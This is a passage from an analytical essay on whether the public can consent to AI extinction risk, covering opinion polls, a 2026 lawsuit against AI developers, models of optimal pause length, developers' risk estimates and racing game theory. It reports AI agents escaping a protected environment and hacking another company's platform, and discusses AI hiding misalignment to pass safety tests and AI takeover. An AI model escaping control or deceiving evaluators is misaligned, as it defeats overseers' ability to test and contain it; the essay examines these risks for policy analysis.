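An online poll by Public First for Politico came closest. It ran on 13–15 September 2026, shortly after warnings from Anthropic employees had made the news. According to a Chinese-language report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik, *民调：大多数美国人认为人工智能毁灭人类的风险真实存在* (2026), 43% of the Americans polled would let their country fall behind in AI if safety required it, while 37% would take the risk to lead. When asked about pausing the development of more advanced systems, 48% supported a pause and 31% wanted development to continue because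 of its benefits. Both questions involve a trade-off, but the benefit was national leadership in one and unspecified in the other, and neither question gave a probability of extinction.

Other polls measured fear of AI rather than acceptance of the risk. Android Central's *Poll shows most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day* reported on the Yahoo News survey, for which YouGov interviewed 1,770 adults online in late October 2025. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of respondents were concerned about a potential threat to human survival, and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

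Answers also depend heavily on the wording of the question. For *US public opinion of AI policy and risk* (2023), Elsey and Moss surveyed 2,444 American adults in April 2023. They estimated that 9% of the public thought extinction from AI at least moderately likely within ten years, and 22% within fifty. YouGov had recently asked a similar question with no time limit and slightly different answer options, and 44% called extinction somewhat or very likely. Elsey and Moss warned that questions on such an unfamiliar subject might collect "pseudo-opinions", which people make up on the spot.

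A person's estimate of the risk, even a considered one, is not a measure of how much risk she would accept. She might think extinction is very likely and accept the danger for her sick child's sake, or put it at 1% and find even that outrageous. In the questionnaire for *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024), people used sliders to rate how likely extinction was within a decade or two and how much it would affect society. They then chose between speeding up, keeping the current pace, slowing down and pausing indefinitely. We could not tell from those answers whether a person who chose to slow down would accept a 10% risk later.

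Researchers could ask people whether someone should build an AI that might provide a particular prize, such as the end of most diseases and an extra 20 years of healthy life. They could tell different groups that the risk of extinction is 1%, 10% or 50%, then repeat the question with a 1,400-year lifespan as the prize. Until somebody does this, Häggström's suspicion that the average person would refuse even a 1% risk remains a guess. The surveys described here were also all conducted in the United States, where only about 4% of the people at risk live.

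### The lawsuit of November 2026

Some people who object to the risk have gone to court. On 12 November 2026, the consumer group Public Citizen and three other nonprofits filed suit in San Francisco against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division. The nonprofits want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models.

The plaintiffs rely on California's Unfair Competition Law. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), they call five practices unlawful: having AI systems repeatedly improve themselves, developing AI at least as capable as people, and deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks, hack other people's computers, or can escape their developers' control. They also accuse the companies of creating a public nuisance, which Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit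 Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) explains as harm to public health and enjoyment.

Much of the plaintiffs' evidence comes from the defendants, including executives' warnings about the end of civilisation. The *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) also quotes Anthropic's warning to investors that a catastrophic AI incident might cause more harm than the whole insurance industry could cover. If that is right, the companies could not compensate the people they injured even if most of humanity survived. The plaintiffs also cite recent incidents, such as one in July 2026 in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped a supposedly protected environment and hacked another company's platform.

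As of 13 November, Bot Mutiny had found no ruling in the case, and no defendant had filed a response. The plaintiffs have to show that the companies have already harmed them, because private parties can sue under this law only if they have lost money or property. According to Swenson, they claim they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the dangers of AI.

States have brought similar cases. Florida sued OpenAI in June and asked the judge in September to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. Claims Journal reported that the judge had not yet ruled and that OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. Eight other states sued OpenAI in October, asking a court to forbid it from developing self-improving AI unless it can ensure that the AI shares human values.

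Other people have sued because they want AI sooner. According to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*, AI users in Florida and California accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google of breaking competition law by publicly agreeing to slow down. They would presumably say nobody asked them about the delay. A patient who might die waiting for a cure has a serious complaint about the delay, as 80-year-old Ruth did.

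Courts can decide whether the companies have broken the law, but they can't consent to the risk for the public. If the nonprofits lose because they cannot prove a financial loss, that won't mean the public has agreed to the risk.

### What would be enough

Häggström thinks collective consent would require democratic elections in which AI risk is central to the campaigns and voters understand it well. He wrote in August 2025 that none of this existed. One country's election would not be enough, since its voters cannot consent on behalf of foreigners. At a minimum, governments representing nearly all of humanity would have to approve the gamble, and their citizens would need a real chance to vote them out over that decision before the gamble was taken.

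Voters would need to know what the developers believe about the risk, why outside experts disagree, and who would control the technology after a success. They would also need more options than "launch now" and "never launch", since someone who rejects a coin flip today might accept a 5% risk in twenty years. Their agreement would mean little if they thought a rival would launch anyway, because someone who votes for one developer out of fear of another might prefer that neither launch.

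A simple majority seems too low for a decision that could kill everyone who voted against it. Any higher figure is partly arbitrary, but requiring two thirds or three quarters would at least stop a narrow and possibly temporary majority from deciding.

Even if every adult agreed, children's consent would remain a problem. About a quarter of humanity is under 15. Parents can accept dangerous surgery for a sick child because the surgery is in the child's interest, but they may not risk a healthy child's life for something that mainly benefits the parents. If success adds 20 years to each life, a coin flip takes an average of 25 years from a child with 70 years ahead of her, so her parents should not accept it. If success brings 1,400 years, they could argue that she stands to gain more than anyone. But she is not dying, and in a decade or so she could decide for herself, so her parents would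 need a very good reason not to wait.

The vote may give the decision political authority over adults who dissent, but each of them can still demand a moral justification, which Wong distinguishes from political authority. A person who loses a vote on a new airport can reasonably be told to accept slightly more danger, because her neighbours do the same when she wins. Winning later votes could not make up for a 50% chance of death. Other people can waive only their own right not to face that risk, so she keeps hers even if they all consent.

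The case for overruling someone who objects is stronger if refusing is about as dangerous as accepting. Suppose an asteroid has a 60% chance of killing everyone, and the only way to deflect it has a 50% chance of doing the same. A government could reasonably go ahead over her objections, because she has no safe alternative to lose. But its justification would be that the attempt improves her chance of survival, which would be just as good a reason without a vote.

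## Whether waiting beats both accepting and refusing

Few people who write about superintelligence want to launch it today or prevent it forever. Yudkowsky and Soares propose a global ban with no end date, but Bostrom reads them as wanting superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay. Bostrom also recommends a pause in many of his models. Much of their disagreement is therefore about how long to wait, which depends on how much harm a delay does and how much safer it makes the launch.

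### What a year's delay costs

Suppose we count only people now alive, and a successful launch would give each of them a very long life. Let p be the risk of extinction today, p₁ the risk in a year's time, and d the chance that a person dies of ordinary causes during that year. Launching now gives each person a 1 − p chance of the long life. To get it after a delay, she must survive both the year and the launch, so waiting is better when

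(1 − d)(1 − p₁) > 1 − p.

Bostrom sets d at 1 in 40. If p is 50%, a year's wait must then raise the chance of a successful launch to at least 51.3%, cutting the risk by about 1.3 percentage points. But his figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year, or 0.76% of roughly 8.2 billion people, and at that rate a cut of 0.4 points is enough. Neither threshold appears in his paper, but both follow from his figures. They leave out the value of the ordinary year people live while waiting, and including it would lower each threshold by less than a tenth of a point.

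The two death rates differ because Bostrom assumes that a person's chance of dying is the same every year, so an average of 40 remaining years means a 1 in 40 chance of dying each year. But most people die when they are old, so a population can have an average of 40 years left even if fewer than 1 in 100 of its members die this year. A rate of 1 in 40 would mean about 560,000 deaths a day, more than three times the actual number. The actual rate is the better guide to a delay of a few years, but it would be too low over several decades because the people now alive would be getting older.

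### How long to wait from a 50% risk

Bostrom calculates the best launch date for several rates of safety progress. At a rate of 10%, the risk falls by a tenth of its current level each year. For a starting risk of 50%, his models give these optimal delays.

| Yearly fall in the risk | Every year of life counts equally | Later years discounted at 3% | Discounted, and life after success twice as good | The same, with a γ of 0.26 | Risk at launch in the last case |
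|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | no delay | never launch | no delay | no delay | 50% |
| 0.1% | no delay | 142 years | no delay | 1.9 years | 49.9% |
| 1% | no delay | 29 years | no delay | 4.4 years | 47.9% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years | 20.6% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.9 years | 3.2 years | 3.6 years | 4.2% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1.7 years | 1.5 years | 1.6 years | 1.3% |

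When every year counts equally, waiting is pointless if the risk falls very slowly and soon becomes unnecessary if it falls very fast. Starting from a 50% risk, the longest delay worth making is just under ten years, which occurs when the risk falls by about 8% a year.

In Bostrom's model, the best time to launch often comes while the risk is still considerable. With 10% progress and no discounting, it comes when the risk is 19%. At that point, another year's delay would lower each person's chance of a long life by about two percentage points, roughly as much as another year of research would raise it. A reader who re-ran the model found that with 5% progress, the best time to launch is when the risk is 32%. Life expectancy is then 774 years, compared with 700 for launching at once.

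At a 3% discount rate, an immediate coin flip is worse than never launching, so the best choice in the model is to wait until the risk is low enough. If the risk falls by only 0.1% a year, that takes 142 years. Everyone now alive would be dead by then, so for them this amounts to refusing. But if life after a success is twice as good, a higher discount rate shortens the best delay, because people want the better life sooner. When the risk falls by 10% a year, the best delay drops from 7.7 years at a discount rate of 1.5% to 5.7 years at 5%.

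All these delays depend on the 1-in-40 death rate. In the undiscounted model, the best moment to launch is when the risk has fallen to about

d / (d + c),

where c is the yearly rate of safety progress. This is nearly the same as the formula in Binder's model, which uses humanity's yearly chance of extinction from other causes in place of a person's chance of dying. With 10% progress and a starting risk of 50%, the results are as follows.

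| What a year's delay costs | Yearly loss | Risk at launch | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binder's chance of extinction from other causes | 0.1% | 1% | nearly 40 years |
| Deaths at the actual rate | 0.76% | 6% | about 20 years |
| Deaths at Bostrom's rate | 2.5% | 19% | 9.4 years |

The 20-year figure is slightly too high, because the death rate among people now alive would rise as they aged. But using the actual rate still roughly doubles the best delay, without giving any weight to future generations.

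Giving future generations some weight has a similar effect. The reader who re-ran Bostrom's model asked how long people would wait if they were willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for those generations. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the delay rises from eight months to 11 years. If the risk starts at 50%, the same method gives a delay of nearly 20 years, with a risk of about 6% at launch.

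Binder also points out that someone who cares mostly about his own survival will launch earlier than is best for humanity. Suppose the risk of extinction is now 50%, and such a developer would launch once it fell to 19%, but humanity should wait until it falls to 1%. If a new safety technique cut the risk to 15%, the developer would launch, though humanity would do better to wait. Publishing safety research could therefore increase the danger if nobody can stop such a developer.

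### Before and after the system exists

Safety research may speed up once researchers have a finished system to study. Bostrom divides the wait into the years before anyone can build superintelligence and a deliberate pause between building it and deploying it widely. In his main scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 3.6 months of the pause and 25% a year for the next twelve months. It then falls by 5% or 10% a year for five years, and by 2% a year after that.

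If the system exists today and the risk is 50%, the first burst of research cuts the risk to 35%, and the following year of research cuts it to 26%. In Bostrom's model, it is best to launch at that point, after 1.3 years, if progress then slows to 5% a year. If progress slows only to 10% a year, the best wait is 4.1 years. A pause of a year or so after building the system would therefore nearly halve the risk, provided the burst of progress happens.

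He also lets the decision-maker shorten the time it takes to build the system. Suppose it would normally arrive in five years, with the risk falling by 5% a year until then. In the model, building it immediately, pausing for 1.3 years and launching at 26% risk is better than taking the full five years, pausing for the same time and launching at 20% risk. He therefore advises reaching the capability quickly and slowing down before deployment.

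That advice depends on the death rate. At 1 in 40, a person has a 72% chance of living to see a successful launch if developers hurry and 68% if they don't. At the actual rate, the chance is 73% if they hurry and 76% if they don't, so someone who doesn't discount the future should prefer the slower route. The model also assumes that the burst of progress will be just as large if researchers have had no time to prepare. And hurrying is dangerous if the pause may never happen, because skipping both the five years and the pause means launching with a 50% chance of failure.

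### Testing before launch

A 50% risk might mean that nobody knows whether a particular system is safe, in which case tests could help. Bostrom models a developer who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, an average of 50%. The developer tests the system each time research has cut the risk by another fifth. A system with a 20% risk fails 20% of tests, and one with an 80% risk fails 80%.

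If the developer ran such a test straight away, a pass would lower the average estimate from 50% to about 20%, while a failure would raise it to 80%. The best policy is to launch early after good results and wait longer after bad ones. If the system exists today and progress eventually slows to 5% a year, testing lengthens the average delay in Bostrom's model from 3.9 years to 5.1 and reduces the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. If progress slows to 10% a year instead, testing shortens the delay from 6.3 years to 4.2 and slightly raises the risk. Compared with a fixed launch date, testing increases expected utility by about 3.6% in the first case and 3% in the second. Bostrom attributes these small gains partly to his assumption that the tests are infrequent and insensitive.

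The tests help because dangerous systems fail them more often than safe ones. But Häggström warns that a misaligned superintelligence might hide its misalignment or its abilities, and he thinks existing systems are beginning to show the situational awareness needed to do this. If the most dangerous systems were the best at passing, a pass would be no reason to launch. Tests are also useless if the developer will launch regardless of the results.

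### Running AI for a while and then stopping

In Jones's simpler model, the AI starts immediately and the planner chooses when to switch it off. The planner should stop once the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, reaches the growth rate divided by the yearly risk of extinction. With 10% growth and a 1% risk, that threshold is ten. A year of life is initially worth six years of consumption, and its value rises as people get richer. Reaching the threshold takes 40 years with logarithmic utility, but only four and a half with a γ of 2.

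The risk in this model never falls, so waiting to start gains nothing. Houlden's extension lets a pause make the AI safer. In one version, AI brings 30% growth and a 1% yearly risk, and a six-month pause cuts that risk to 0.95% or 0.9%. The pause raises welfare by up to 3.3% when extra wealth loses value slowly as people get richer and the planner gives the future a lot of weight. In most other cases, it lowers welfare slightly because growth starts later.

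Houlden then looked for the best length of pause and at first found pausing worthwhile only under fairly narrow conditions. In August 2025, he added a note saying that the code behind these results had mistakenly found local optima, meaning choices that were better than similar ones but not necessarily the best overall. The corrected code recommends pauses in some further cases. If the original search settled on no pause in those cases, a short pause must be worse than none there, and a longer one better. The apparent failure of a six-month pause is therefore weak evidence against a pause of several years.

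Unlike Bostrom, Jones and Houlden also assume that people can switch the AI off and keep the wealth it has produced. If a superintelligence could prevent that, the risk would come mainly at launch, and Bostrom's and Binder's models would fit better.

### How a pause could make things worse

The discussion so far has counted only lost time as a drawback of delay. Bostrom lists fourteen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. Governments might pause too early and lose the public's patience before a pause would be most useful. They might write rules that create paperwork without reducing the danger. Work might move to secret programmes or less cooperative countries, or into the military if national security is exempt.

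A pause could also leave a large stock of unused computing power. If governments stop companies from training new models while chips and algorithms keep improving, developers could make a sudden leap when the pause ends, and society would have had no experience of the systems in between. In Bostrom's extreme case, the pause lasts until people can run superintelligence on ordinary home computers, where nobody can control it. *How do AI timelines affect existential risk* also lists surplus hardware and war as factors that could make AI more dangerous, but concludes that delay tends to reduce total existential risk if the risk from AI is high compared with all other risks. A 50% risk from AI would presumably be high enough.

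A temporary pause might also become permanent. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. The people in charge might always be healthy enough to prefer another few decades of safety research, and when they grew old, younger people with the same preference would replace them. This would not happen in Bostrom's model if the risk is falling, because each year's recalculation of the best delay would start from a lower risk and give a shorter delay. One reader of his paper argued otherwise, claiming that every recalculation would give the same delay. The problem is one of willpower and politics, and competition between developers would probably limit it unless one developer or an international body controlled the timing.

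Another reader objected that many items on the list describe failed pauses, whereas a successful one would also cover chips and algorithms and would end when people agreed that the technology was safe. This is a fair reply to the claim that the list proves pausing is a bad idea. But people can only attempt a successful pause, so the chance of failure has to count against attempting one.

The type of pause matters too. Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for a leading developer to spend its lead on safety, since this needs no new regulator and ends when a competitor catches up. He thinks the current lead is only a few months. In his scenarios, that is about enough time for the first burst of research, which cuts the risk from 50% to 35%, but not for the year that brings it down to 26%. A government moratorium could last longer, but with a greater danger of militarisation or a permanent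 ban. An international agreement could stop work from moving abroad, but might require oppressive enforcement.

### Which facts would settle the matter

The most important unknown is how fast the risk would fall. The rates in these models are assumptions, and waiting does not reduce the risk unless somebody uses the time well. Anyone who puts the risk at 50% should therefore estimate what it would be after another year of serious safety research. If her answer is 45%, she should wait under either death rate. If it is 49.5%, she should wait if she uses the actual death rate but launch if she uses Bostrom's. If she thinks the risk would stay at 50%, this kind of delay would not benefit people now alive.

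If medical progress cut ordinary death rates to the level Bostrom expects after a successful launch, his pause would lengthen from 1.3 years to 6.3, or to about 15 with a discount rate of 1.5%. People would then lose little by waiting for a safer system.

The other main unknown is whether anyone can enforce a delay. Suppose a ten-year pause would cut the risk from 50% to 20% if it held, but if it collapsed after five years, somebody would launch a hurried system with a 60% risk. At the actual death rate, attempting the pause improves a person's chance of living to see a successful launch if the pause is at least 32% likely to hold. At Bostrom's rate, it has to be at least 54% likely to hold.

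Even a pause that held might turn into a permanent ban. In the same example, at the actual death rate, a ten-year pause would raise the life expectancy of people now alive as long as the chance of a permanent ban was below about 35%. At the death rate Bostrom uses, the limit is about 22%. Someone who also cares about humanity's survival could accept a higher chance of a ban, because people living under it could still change their minds.

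## What developers say the odds are, and what their choices imply

A pause holds only if the developers who could break it decide not to or somebody stops them. Several have said publicly how dangerous they think their work is and have continued it. Their statements and choices together give some idea of the risk they would accept.

### Who has given which figure

Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX and its AI division, has given odds several times. In March 2024, according to TechRadar's *Top AI researcher says AI will end humanity*, he said there was some chance that AI would end humanity, and that he probably agreed with Hinton on 10% or 20%. When the editor of *The Economist* asked in July 2026 whether he still held that view, he did not dispute the figure, according to the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn. By September he put the chance of a bad outcome at 10% and of a good one at 90%, in an interview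 with China Media Group covered in Life.ru's *Личный R2-D2 вместо восстания машин* (2026). His latest figure is at the bottom of his old range, even though a bad outcome sounds like a broader event than extinction.

Amodei gave his 25% at an Axios event on 17 September 2025. The interviewer had asked for his "p(doom)", which Axios explained as the chance that AI destroys humanity. Amodei said he hated the term and answered that things might go "really, really badly", which could also describe a permanent dictatorship or a loss of human control. So he has not said that the chance of extinction is 25%. His two figures also add up to 100%, which leaves no room for a middling future and suggests that he meant them loosely.

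In September 2026, a researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, where he had worked for about four months after a longer period at OpenAI. He wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives". Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, quotes Hubinger's reply that Coxon was correct and that AI "could kill all humans". Hubinger put the chance of this above 10% within the next decade. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence.

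On 12 September, Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down. Musk answered "Dario is right", and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, also agreed (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). Altman said that pacing did not mean stopping, but that development "should be slower than it otherwise could be" (ABC7, 2026, *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*). Amodei described a disaster far short of human extinction, in which a swarm of AI agents would take over the internet within six to twelve months and do hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of damage.

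Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI and joined its board in September, has estimated the odds of a third kind of event, AI taking over or disempowering humanity. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel on 16 November (*Paul Christiano*, 2026), he put the chance of this happening within a year closer to 10% than to 1%. He thought it would be significantly more than 10% if developers went at full speed without serious precautions. He was speaking as a private citizen, not for OpenAI.

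| Person | Date | Figure | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk | March 2024 | 10% or 20% | AI ends humanity |
| Amodei | September 2025 | 25% | AI goes "really, really badly" |
| Hubinger | September 2026 | above 10% | AI kills everyone within a decade |
| Musk | September 2026 | 10% | AI turns out badly |
| Christiano | November 2026 | closer to 10% than to 1% | AI takes over within a year |

None of these figures is close to one half. The closest from someone who has worked on these systems is the estimate of about 50% that Growiec and Prettner attribute to Hinton, who left Google in 2023. Axios, however, reported his figure for extinction as 10% to 20%. In an April 2023 post, *My views on "doom"*, Christiano put the chance that humanity would irreversibly damage its future within ten years of building powerful AI at 46%. He put the chance of most people dying in that time at 20%, so most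 of the 46% came from other ways of damaging the future.

Christiano also told Patel that no single current approach had better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. The risk of extinction could still be lower than 50%, because several approaches might work together and people might survive a loss of control. If the chance of losing control were 50%, and half of those cases ended in extinction, the risk of extinction would be 25%.

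Others close to AI development think the danger is tiny or decline to put a number on it. LeCun, whose company also builds AI, ranks it far below nuclear war. A senior Pentagon official dismissed the warnings as a "doom loop" after Coxon's resignation, according to *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026). Lila Ibrahim, an executive at Google DeepMind, thinks the odds of extinction are not zero but is wary of giving a percentage (Fortune, 2026). Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, has called the underlying risk "actually pretty high" but is optimistic that people will avoid it.

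Even careful estimates of extinction risk can be inconsistent. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, describes a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers by the group AI Impacts. The typical respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause extinction or something similarly severe. When the question was specifically about such an outcome resulting from humans losing control of AI, the typical answer was 10%. Losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause a catastrophe, so the second figure should have been no higher than the first. These answers may be good evidence that researchers are worried, but they don't establish whether the risk is 5% or 10%.

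### Risk per year, per release and in total

These figures also cover different periods. Christiano's 10% is the risk of a takeover this year. He doesn't claim that it would stay constant, but if it did, the chance of a takeover would pass one half in the seventh year. He thinks there is about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down, and that most of the danger comes from superintelligence. If all of it does, his 10% means about a 30% risk of takeover once somebody builds superintelligence.

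Hubinger's forecast needs the same adjustment. His 10% presumably allows for the possibility that nobody builds superintelligence within a decade. If he thought there was a 60% chance that somebody would, and that nothing weaker could kill everyone, the risk from building it would be about 17%. The choice is whether to build it, so this higher figure is the one to compare with the break-even risk.

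Companies usually decide about one model at a time. As Häggström warned, a small risk per release can add up to a large one.

| Risk per release | Total after 5 releases | After 10 | After 35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 1.5% | 3% | 10% |
| 0.82% | 4% | 8% | 25% |
| 2% | 10% | 18% | 51% |

A company that releases four models a year would release 35 in just under nine years. Five companies at that pace would together do so in less than two. So a person who would never accept a coin flip could end up taking one by approving a series of 2% risks that each seemed tolerable.

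The table assumes that the risks are independent, like separate throws of a die, but they may not be. Suppose all the models rely on the same alignment method, and the only danger is a 2% chance that this method fails in a way that kills everyone. If it works for the first model, it works for all of them, so the total risk after 35 releases is still 2%. The real situation is probably between these two cases, because new models share methods with old ones but can also do things that old ones could not. A safe release is therefore some evidence that the next one will be safe, but weaker evidence when the next model is much more capable.

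A company would have to keep the risk from each release to about 0.3% to hold the total risk below 10% over 35 independent releases. No test of a new model can measure a risk that small, so a company that wants to limit the total has to decide in advance how many such risks it will take.

### How good the future would have to be

Suppose that one developer could decide whether anyone builds superintelligence, and that refusing were safe. If she is risk-neutral, going ahead makes sense only if V is at least 1/(1 − p). If she gives bad outcomes extra weight using r(x) = x², V must be at least 1/(1 − p)².

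The last two columns show which of Jones's planners (with γ near 1, 2 or 3) would also go ahead, either for 10% growth alone or for 10% growth and halved mortality.

| Risk of extinction | V needed, risk-neutral | V needed, r(x) = x² | Jones's planners who accept for growth alone | Who accept for growth and half the mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.11 | 1.23 | γ near 1 only | all three |
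| 25% | 1.33 | 1.78 | γ near 1 only | all three |
| 50% | 2 | 4 | none | γ near 1 only |

Someone who expects AI to halve the death rate could accept a 10% or even a 25% risk without exceeding any of these planners' limits. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) puts medicine first among the benefits he hopes for. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases in five to ten years, and mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. The planners with a γ of 2 or 3 would refuse even a 10% risk if they expected only faster growth.

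But Jones's planners are risk-neutral. With squared weights, the planner with a γ of 2 would accept at most a 16% risk, even in exchange for growth and halved mortality. That planner could accept a 10% risk but not a 25% risk.

Amodei's 25% also has to be divided between extinction and other disasters. Suppose 10 points are extinction and 15 are a permanent loss of control. If life after losing control is worth 0.3, with the baseline at 1, the V needed to justify the risk falls from 1.33 to 1.27. If it is worth −1, because people survive in misery, the V needed rises to 1.53. We can't tell from his phrase "really, really badly" which is closer to what he meant.

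Developers who justify the risk by how good the future could be have a harder time justifying a decision not to wait. Amodei writes that slowing down might give us an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability, and that this could "greatly reduce the risk". Suppose two years would cut the risk from 25% to 15%. If V is the value of a good future, launching now is worth 0.75V. At the actual death rate, about 1.5% of people would die during the wait, so launching later is worth about 0.84V to the average person. Waiting is better however large V is, because V is the same in both cases. The prospect of a very good future therefore can't by itself justify building superintelligence before researchers have taken the time to make it safer, even if it can justify building it eventually.

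Musk's interview with *The Economist* shows how easily a personal choice can replace a choice for everyone. The editor asked whether he would board one of his rockets if it had a 10% to 20% chance of exploding and killing him, and he said yes. He needs a V of only 1.25 to accept a 20% risk for himself, and he is entitled to set his own V. In July 2025, he had said that even if AI turned out badly, he would "at least like to be alive to see it happen", but a farmer in Malawi may not share that benefit.

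The person who launches also gains things the public does not, such as a fortune and a place in history. If V is 1.2 for most people but 1.5 for a company's founder, most people should refuse any risk above 17%, while the founder should accept up to 33%. A launch with a 25% risk would therefore benefit the founder on average but leave most people worse off.

### "Somebody else will build it"

Most developers would deny that they decide alone. Musk told *The Economist* that he could not stop AI even if he wanted to. Samuel Marks, who leads an AI oversight team at Anthropic, wrote that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors, as Nolan reported. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei explains that he and his colleagues founded Anthropic because they believed a careful company could make the overall risk from AI lower than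 it would be without that company.

This defence replaces the total risk of extinction with the marginal risk, which is how much one developer's participation changes the total. If the total is 25% without Anthropic and 22% with it, Anthropic's marginal risk is minus three percentage points. Its founders could then believe that AI has a 22% chance of killing everyone and still think that they are making people safer. If the good future is equally good with or without Anthropic, V cancels out, and their decision to build is no evidence of how large a risk they would accept for a better future.

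The answer then depends on what other developers would do. Suppose we are one of two developers who care only about preventing extinction, and we think we are more careful than our rival.

| | The rival builds | The rival does not build |
|---|---|---|
| We build | 22% | 20% |
| We do not build | 25% | 2% |

If the rival is going to build, our building too lowers the total risk from 25% to 22%, perhaps because the rival copies our safety methods. If the rival is going to hold back, our building raises the total risk from 2%, which comes from other causes, to 20%. So we should make the same choice as the rival.

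A developer must be very sure that its rival will build to justify building itself. If the chance that the rival builds is q, the total risk is 2 + 23q points if the developer holds back and 20 + 2q if it builds. Holding back is therefore safer unless q is above 86%. A developer who thinks there is even a one-in-five chance that the rival would also stay out should not build, since building lowers the risk by three points if the rival builds but raises it by eighteen if the rival doesn't.

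The table supports the defence less well when read from the rival's position. If the rival accepts our figures, it should hold back whatever we do. Its building would raise the risk from 20% to 22% if we build, and from 2% to 25% if we don't. Knowing this, we could hold back too, and the risk would be 2%. Both developers would build only if the rival wants something besides safety or disagrees with us about who is more careful.

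Suppose the other developer thinks that the 20% applies to itself and the 25% to us. Each developer then has the same reason to build if the other does. Both could hold back, with a 2% risk, or both could build, with a risk of about 22%, and in either case neither would want to change course alone. Game theorists call this an assurance game because two players who would both prefer to hold back may fail to do so for lack of trust.

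Something like this disagreement seems to exist. Coxon wrote that Anthropic's staff understand the dangers but are "locked in a race to get there first" because they believe no rival would behave as responsibly. If five companies each believe they are the most careful, at least four are wrong, and for those four the three-point reduction may be an increase.

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei calls the belief that doom is inevitable "false and self-fulfilling". The belief that a rival will certainly build the technology can also be self-fulfilling, because each company that acts on it gives the others more reason to believe it.

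### Whether developers can trust one another

An agreement to hold back needs a way to check that everyone has kept it. In the first step of his September plan, Amodei proposes that outside evaluators work inside each company, with the same access as employees, to verify its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others. In his November essay, Amodei wrote that the evaluators had begun work and that a White House accord had recommended similar steps for the industry.

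The next two steps are harder. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on how fast they progress, but some kinds of coordination are legally difficult without government support. Democratic governments would then try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, whose compliance is harder to verify. According to a reporter interviewed in a TPT broadcast, Coxon goes further and thinks competition between companies and the race with China prevent any private company from developing AI safely, so governments have to step in.

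Theft is another obstacle. Christiano told Patel that security at the leading companies is too weak, so if one of them built a very powerful system and delayed it for safety reasons, someone might steal the system or the methods behind it. A rival that had promised not to build could then launch a stolen copy. Christiano thinks companies should stop improving their algorithms until they can protect them. In the example, better security lowers the chance that someone else will launch if one company holds back.

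Companies' actions so far have been mixed. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, signed a letter asking for tools to slow automated AI research. In August, OpenAI said it would slow the development of its newest model, Astra, because of cybersecurity concerns. But it later told reporters that it had begun training a significantly more powerful model on 28 August. A competitor watching OpenAI that month could have found evidence that it would slow down and evidence that it would not.

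The example also leaves out the value of a good future. Suppose people get V if we build alone and succeed. Building is then worth 0.8V and holding back is worth 0.98, so if V is above about 1.23, we should build even when we know that the rival won't. A developer who thinks AI will make the future twice as good therefore can't claim that competition is the only reason for going ahead, unless holding back means waiting for a safer launch. Amodei doesn't claim that it is. He calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because of AI's benefits. His proposal to slow down fits this position better than refusing to build would, because it reduces the risk without giving up the benefits.

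### What profit changes

Quartz reported that Amodei describes the trillions of dollars at stake in AI as a "trap". We can add money to the example by measuring a developer's profit as the extra risk of extinction it would accept to earn that profit. Suppose the profit from building alone is worth 10 percentage points of risk, and the profit from building alongside a rival is worth 5, because the two share the market. The developer would then treat the 20% risk from building alone as if it were 10%, and the 22% risk from building together as if it were 17%.

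The developer still prefers to hold back if it knows its rival will too. But profit makes it need far more trust in the rival before it holds back. It now builds whenever the chance that the rival builds is above 50%, down from 86%.

Larger profits remove any reason for a developer to hold back. For example, profits might be worth 20 points to a developer that builds alone and 10 points to each developer when both build.

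| How bad the result is for us, after counting our profit | The rival builds | The rival does not build |
|---|---|---|
| We build | 12 | 0 |
| We do not build | 25 | 2 |

Building is now better for us whatever the rival does, and the same is true for the rival if its profits are similar. So both build, and each ends up with 12, which is worse for both than the 2 they would have had by holding back together. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to hold back is no longer enough, because each side would gain by breaking it. The public fares worse than either developer because it faces the full 22% risk and gets none of the profit.

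A government could change this without banning anything, by penalizing a developer that breaks an agreement. If the penalty were worth more than two points, building alone would be worse for that developer than holding back together. The two would then be back in the assurance game, where reliable inspections might be enough.

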